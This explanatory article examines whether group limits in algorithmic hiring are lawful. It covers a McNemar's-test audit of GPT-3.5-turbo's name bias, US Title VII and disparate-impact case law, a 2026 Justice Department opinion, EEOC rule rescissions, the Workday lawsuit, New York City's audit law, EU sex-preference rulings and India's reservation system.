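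When the employer has used group limits, the auditor can learn little about whether its scores are biased from the final counts for each group. A program that badly underrates C will still produce a 6/3/1 list if the limits require one. The auditor needs to see the list that the scores alone would have produced, or to run the program again on matched résumés.

With matched résumés, only the pairs that receive different answers help to show which group the program favours. GPT-3.5-turbo said yes only to the white name in 953 pairs and only to the Black name in 443. If names made no difference, these numbers (b and c) should be about equal. McNemar's test measures the imbalance as

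(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

By chance alone, the value would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time, and here it is 186. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but Gao and colleagues used four pairs for each job advertisement, and a model may treat all four alike. They therefore repeated the analysis with each advertisement, rather than each pair, as the unit, and their main conclusions did not change.

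## Are group limits lawful?

Whether group limits are lawful depends on the country, the attribute that defines the groups, and whether the limits decide who is interviewed or who is hired. Reserving jobs for a racial group is usually illegal in the United States, while India requires public employers to reserve jobs for certain castes and tribes.

### Two ways to break American law

Suppose groups A, B and C are racial groups and the employer with 100 applicants is American. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids the employer from engaging in disparate treatment, which means treating any individual worse because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Because the rule protects individuals, the employer can't answer a rejected applicant from A by pointing out that most places went to A. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed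 that members of majority groups don't need more evidence than other plaintiffs to bring a disparate-treatment claim.

An employer can also break Title VII without treating anyone differently, by using a practice that looks neutral but excludes one group more than another without sufficient reason. This is called disparate impact, and the Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school education or a pass in an intelligence test for some jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and neither was significantly related to doing the work well. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

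Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A claim now has three steps, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice, such as the scoring program, causes the unequal outcome.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
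3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less unequal results.

So if the employer keeps its 8/2/0 selection, applicants from C may sue over the scores. If it gives someone from C a place because of race, the person who loses that place may sue instead.

Title VII settles part of this conflict. It does not require employers to favor a group because of an imbalance in numbers, and since 1991 it has forbidden them to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-off scores, on the basis of race or sex. The best 6/3/1 selection has a different cut-off for each group, which is close to what Congress prohibited. Adding bonus points to every score in B and C would be even closer. Courts may still have to decide whether a program's rating of a CV counts as a test.

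### A warning sign, not a quota

In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines' four-fifths rule flags any group whose selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The agencies use the rule only to decide what to investigate. They may also act on a smaller gap if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying.

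An employer that fails the four-fifths test can validate its selection procedure instead of equalising its selection rates. To do this, it collects evidence that the scores predict job performance or that the test samples the actual work. The guidelines also aren't binding law. The EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* (2026) notes that the agency can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, records and reporting. In 1988, four Supreme Court justices described the four-fifths rule as no more than a rule of thumb for the courts.

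A balanced final result is not a complete defence either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion to supervisor. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the final result did not excuse the test, because the Black candidates who failed it had lost their own chance of promotion. An employer whose scores unfairly underrate group C therefore can't cure the problem by reserving a place for C's highest scorer, since the other members of C can still challenge the scores.

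### When an employer fears the numbers

The leading case on the conflict between the two kinds of claim is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave 118 firefighters exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. The pass rate for Black candidates was 54% of the white pass rate on one exam and 59% on the other. Under the rules for filling the vacancies, no Black candidate was eligible for immediate promotion. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued.

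The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four. The majority held that an employer can make such a decision because of race only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The exams clearly failed the four-fifths test, which was enough to bring a claim but not to win it. New Haven would have been liable only if the exams were also unrelated to the job, or if the city had refused an equally good alternative. Failing the four-fifths test therefore doesn't by itself entitle an employer to impose group limits.

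The Court gave employers more freedom before a test takes place, when they may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Once candidates have taken a test on announced terms, however, they can reasonably expect the employer to use the results.

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had acted unlawfully by considering applicants' race in admissions. It objected that the universities' goals were too vague to measure, that their racial categories were arbitrary, and that their programmes had no end date. The majority also reasoned that college admissions are "zero-sum", so a benefit to some applicants comes at the expense of others. That reasoning applies to any selection for a fixed number of places.

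The decision rests on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds public bodies, and on Title VI, which covers institutions that receive federal money. It rules out most racial minimums in university admissions, but universities may still consider what an applicant writes about the effect of race on their life, if this bears on the applicant's character or abilities. The decision did not interpret Title VII, address preferences by sex, or abolish disparate-impact claims. But Justice Gorsuch pointed out in a separate opinion that Titles VI and VII use similar words, and opponents of preferences in hiring now rely on that comparison.

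### Three designs for the employer

**A minimum among the people hired** is the riskiest design. If the employer hired ten people and required 6/3/1, the applicant from A who scored 86 could show that someone who scored 82 got a job because of race. An upper bound is at least as hard to defend, since it excludes people from A once their group is full. A limit is less risky when it doesn't change who is hired. If the employer requires at least one person from B and would have hired two anyway, no applicant loses a job because of the rule.

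Two older decisions leave a narrow exception. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed a company and a union to reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers. Fewer than 2% of the plant's skilled craft workers were Black, compared with 39% of the local workforce, and the plan was to end once the shares matched. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Court let a California county promote a woman who scored 73 in an interview over a man who scored 75. No woman held any of the agency's 238 skilled craft jobs. The county had set goals but reserved no posts, and it treated sex as one factor among several.

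Under these decisions, a plan must address a clear imbalance in jobs traditionally closed to a group, be temporary, and not unnecessarily harm other workers. For skilled jobs, the benchmark is the group's share of people with the relevant qualifications. A permanent rule that matches every selection to the applicant pool meets few of these conditions. Only the Supreme Court can overrule the two cases, but the Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later decisions may have undermined them.

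**A minimum on the interview list** leaves the final choice open, and its legal position is less settled. Defenders compare it with advertising the job more widely, and a federal appeals court held in 1997 that efforts to recruit minority and female applicants are not discrimination in themselves. But unlike an advertisement, a reserved place on a list of ten removes another applicant. If C's applicant with 83 replaces B's with 84, B's applicant loses any chance of the job.

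Title VII also forbids employers from classifying applicants in ways that tend to deprive them of opportunities. In March 2025 guidance, the EEOC listed selection for interviews and placement in a candidate pool among the decisions the law covers. An employer could reduce the risk by interviewing an eleventh person instead of replacing the tenth. Nobody would lose an interview, but the employer would still have used race to offer one. LinkedIn's limits on search results raise a milder version of the same issue, because a recruiter can keep scrolling to see candidates further down.

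**Checking the results and then changing the model** is the safest design under *Ricci*. The employer selects applicants by the announced method and then measures each group's selection rate. Suppose it finds that the program marks down anyone with a gap in employment, that this excludes many members of C, and that such gaps don't predict performance. It removes the penalty and uses the new model for the next set of applicants, with the same standard for everyone. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argued in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that *Ricci* does not prevent employers from auditing and revising their software in this way.

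The Office of Legal Counsel objects even to this design if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, because it considers a neutral change made for that purpose to be intentional discrimination. This view is hard to reconcile with the third step of a disparate-impact claim, under which an employer can be liable for refusing an equally effective method with less unequal results. An employer has a stronger defense if it can show that it changed the model to predict performance better, and that the new model does so.

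Federal law is more permissive about age and disability. The law against age discrimination protects people aged 40 and over, and in 2004 the Supreme Court held that it doesn't stop an employer from favouring older workers over younger ones. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, people without disabilities can't sue an employer for favouring someone with a disability. A minimum for older workers or people with disabilities can therefore be lawful where the same minimum for a racial group would not be, though some state laws also protect younger workers.

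### The Justice Department's opinion

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop pursuing disparate-impact cases as far as possible. The EEOC complied, then asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, whether its approach to disparate impact was constitutional. On 9 June 2026 the Office said the approach was unconstitutional. It reasoned that the agency's guidelines press employers to seek proportional results, and that the government may not push private employers into discrimination it could not practise itself.

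The opinion does not reject disparate impact altogether. It treats unequal results as a way to detect hidden intent, and proposes three limits:

- An employer needs to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and similar requirements are presumed to be related to the job.
- The applicant must prove that the particular practice caused the unequal outcome.
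- The applicant must identify an available alternative that has less unequal results and serves the employer equally well, including on cost.

These limits would make it hard to challenge a scoring program. The employer could rely on the presumption without validating the scores, and an applicant would rarely know enough about the program to propose a better one. Title VII makes causation somewhat easier to prove, since it allows a court to treat a decision process as a single practice if nobody can separate its parts.

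The argument about incentives has some force. For ten places in the interview pool, 6/3/1 is the only division that passes the four-fifths test, so an employer determined to pass would have to act as if it had a quota. Validation is a demanding alternative, since the Office counts between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study. New Haven's decision to discard its exams shows that fear of a lawsuit can lead an employer to act on race.

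Critics reply that the law doesn't require proportional results. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises a rebuttal published on 1 July by former EEOC officials, including two former chairs. The officials point out that Title VII has prohibited practices that "tend to deprive" people of opportunities since 1964, whatever the motive. They object that the opinion relies heavily on a separate opinion by Justice Scalia in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. They also describe disparate impact as one of the few legal protections against untested hiring software.

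Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson make a similar case in a reply whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that the Office misdescribes how employers and applicants prove their cases and offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. They also argue that Congress had the power to prohibit unjustified barriers and that courts should keep enforcing the prohibition.

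The critics have the stronger argument about the statute's text. In 1991 Congress put the burden of justifying a practice back on the employer, after the Supreme Court had moved it to the worker. A presumption that tests are related to the job shifts part of that burden back to the worker. The outcome of the constitutional argument is harder to predict. In 2009 and 2015 the Supreme Court avoided deciding whether disparate-impact law conflicts with equal protection. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) it narrowed a comparable rule about unequal results in voting law.

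For now, the opinion changes what the federal government enforces but not Title VII itself. It binds only the EEOC, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Courts need not follow it, and private applicants and state agencies can still sue. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that some lawyers see the opinion as groundwork for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*. One lawyer in the article warns employers that courts may not hear cases about today's decisions until after the current president leaves office.

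### Which federal rules are going?

The EEOC has also begun to withdraw its own rules and guidance. Several of these steps are easy to confuse.

| Rule or guidance | Latest reported step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action | Rescinded on 6 July 2026 | No longer in force; *Weber* and *Johnson* still stand |
| 1978 Uniform Guidelines, with the four-fifths rule | Rescission sent to the White House for review in October 2026 | In force until a final rule takes effect |
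| 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records | EEOC vote to rescind in October 2026 | Separate from the Uniform Guidelines |
| Employers' annual demographic reports | Proposal to end them, July 2026 | Required until a final rule takes effect |

Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes the rules under White House review as decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintentional discrimination. These are almost certainly the Uniform Guidelines. According to Constangy's *The Big Ten*, the EEOC's July agenda listed a final rule to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and a proposal to end the related record-keeping duties. Colvin's (2026) *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* covers a different document, the guidance on criminal records.

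Withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines would remove the EEOC's official four-fifths threshold, but applicants could still use selection rates as evidence in court. The record-keeping proposal may matter more in practice, because if employers stop recording how many people from each group apply and are selected, no one can calculate those rates later.

Companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, report the number of their workers by sex, race and job category each year on EEO-1 forms. The forms cover employees but not applicants, so they can't show whether a selection meets its limits. However, they may prompt an investigation if they show that a company employs almost nobody from one group in its senior jobs.

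On 21 July the EEOC voted two to one to propose ending the requirement. The EEOC argues that Congress never required these reports, that they do little to help enforce the law, and that they cost employers about $273 million a year. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, adds that the forms may encourage companies to discriminate in order to improve their figures. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that opponents say the agency will lose a tool for finding patterns of discrimination. Employers could also lose figures that can help them defend themselves. Weinberg (2026) reports in *News & Commentary* that in November the EEOC ended federal agencies' duty to report workforce data by race, national origin and sex.

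### The case against Workday

Private lawsuits continue whatever the EEOC does. The most important one about hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday in 2023 after employers that used its products had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024 the federal court in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. If that theory succeeds, a company that only supplies scores could be liable for their unequal effects.

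More than 15,000 people have joined the age part of the case, which the court provisionally allowed to go ahead as a collective action in May 2025. The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants on race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked the judge to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes its filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened most of the people who joined, and that each employer configured the features differently. Applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

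These are one side's arguments, and the court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The dispute over causation would arise in any challenge to a scoring program. Someone who sees only a rejection can't tell whether the score, a recruiter or a stronger applicant was responsible. If courts require each applicant to prove separately what caused their rejection, few will be able to afford to sue.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion expressly excludes age discrimination, so it doesn't cover the age claims, which are the largest part of the Workday case. But federal appeals courts in Atlanta and Chicago have held that job applicants, unlike employees, can't sue for disparate impact under the age law. Those rulings don't bind the court in California.

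### States and cities that require measurement

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to measure selection rates but sets no required rates. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor divides the group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

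The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though publishing it gives possible plaintiffs useful evidence. The employer may not raise the ratio by reserving places for a racial group, because Title VII still applies. The audit fits the third design, in which measurement leads to a better model.

Fines can reach $1,500 for each repeated violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. But a state audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement ineffective, because officials had misdirected complaints and checked published audits only superficially, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The city has agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations.

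Several states have gone in the opposite direction from the federal government. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Since October, Connecticut has not allowed employers to defend themselves by blaming an automated tool, although the state's civil rights commission may consider their testing for bias. Epstein Becker Green lists New York and New Jersey among the states that expanded disparate-impact liability after the federal retreat. A company that hires nationwide therefore still has good reason to measure its selection rates.

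### Europe: preference for the equally qualified

European Union law allows employers to favour the under-represented sex within limits that the Court of Justice set out in a series of cases:

- In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically gave jobs to women who were as well qualified as the men.
- In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because employers still had to assess each candidate individually and could choose a man if reasons specific to him tilted the balance.
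- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man unless the difference was very large.

These conditions exclude an ordinary minimum number of women hired, which can require an employer to choose a woman over a much stronger male candidate. European law permits something closer to a tie-break. Software that scores people to the nearest point will seldom produce ties. An employer could create more by treating everyone above a pass mark as equal, but a British tribunal rejected this in 2019 under a similar domestic rule. Cheshire Police had treated 127 candidates who passed its selection process as equally good, then favoured applicants from under-represented groups. The tribunal found that the force had discriminated against a white heterosexual man who was better qualified than some of those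 it hired.

EU law gives employers more freedom in choosing whom to interview than in choosing whom to hire. In *Badeck* (2000), the Court of Justice accepted a rule in the German state of Hesse for jobs in which women were under-represented. The rule required public employers to interview either at least as many women as men or all the qualified women who applied. The Court reasoned that this gave qualified women an extra opportunity without determining who got the job. The second design is therefore easier to defend in Europe than in the United States, at least for limits based on sex.

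A 2022 EU directive required large listed companies to draw at least 40% of their non-executive directors from each sex by 30 June 2026. Member states could instead choose a target of 33% across all directors. Under the 40% target, the required number of seats is whichever comes closest to 40% without exceeding 49%. A company with five non-executive directors needs two from the under-represented sex, and a company with nine needs four. A company with four needs only one, or 25%, because two would be 50%.

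The directive is less rigid than a lower bound in an algorithm. A company that misses the target must set clear criteria in advance, use them to compare candidates and normally prefer the under-represented sex when two candidates are equally qualified. A rejected candidate can ask to see the criteria and the comparison. National law must provide penalties for violations, such as fines or the cancellation of an appointment. Norway, which is outside the EU, adopted a true quota in 2003 that required about 40% of each sex on the boards of public companies and allowed courts to dissolve companies that failed to comply.

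### India: reserved places as part of equality

India's constitution expressly allows the state to reserve places for disadvantaged groups. For jobs filled by open national competition, the central government reserves 15% for Scheduled Castes, 7.5% for Scheduled Tribes and 27% for Other Backward Classes. These percentages apply to the final selection, the stage at which American law restricts group limits most. Members of these groups can also win open places, which don't count toward the reserved share. The Supreme Court of India has treated reservation as a means to equality since the 1970s, whereas American courts treat racial preferences as an exception that needs special justification.

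In *Indra Sawhney* (1992), India's Supreme Court held that reserved places should not normally exceed half the total. The three shares add up to 49.5%. The ceiling explains why Other Backward Classes have 27%, although the commission that recommended this figure estimated that they made up about 52% of the population. The Court also excluded the better-off members of these classes (the "creamy layer") so that the most advantaged families would not take all the benefit.

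A constitutional amendment in 2019 reserved up to another 10% of places for poorer people outside the three categories, which brought the total reserved share to 59.5%. The Court upheld the amendment by three votes to two in 2022. In 2024 it allowed states to divide the Scheduled Castes into smaller groups with their own shares, because some castes had gained far more than others from the common quota. Reservation applies mainly to government jobs, education and elected bodies. A private Indian employer choosing ten of its 100 applicants generally does not have to reserve places by caste.
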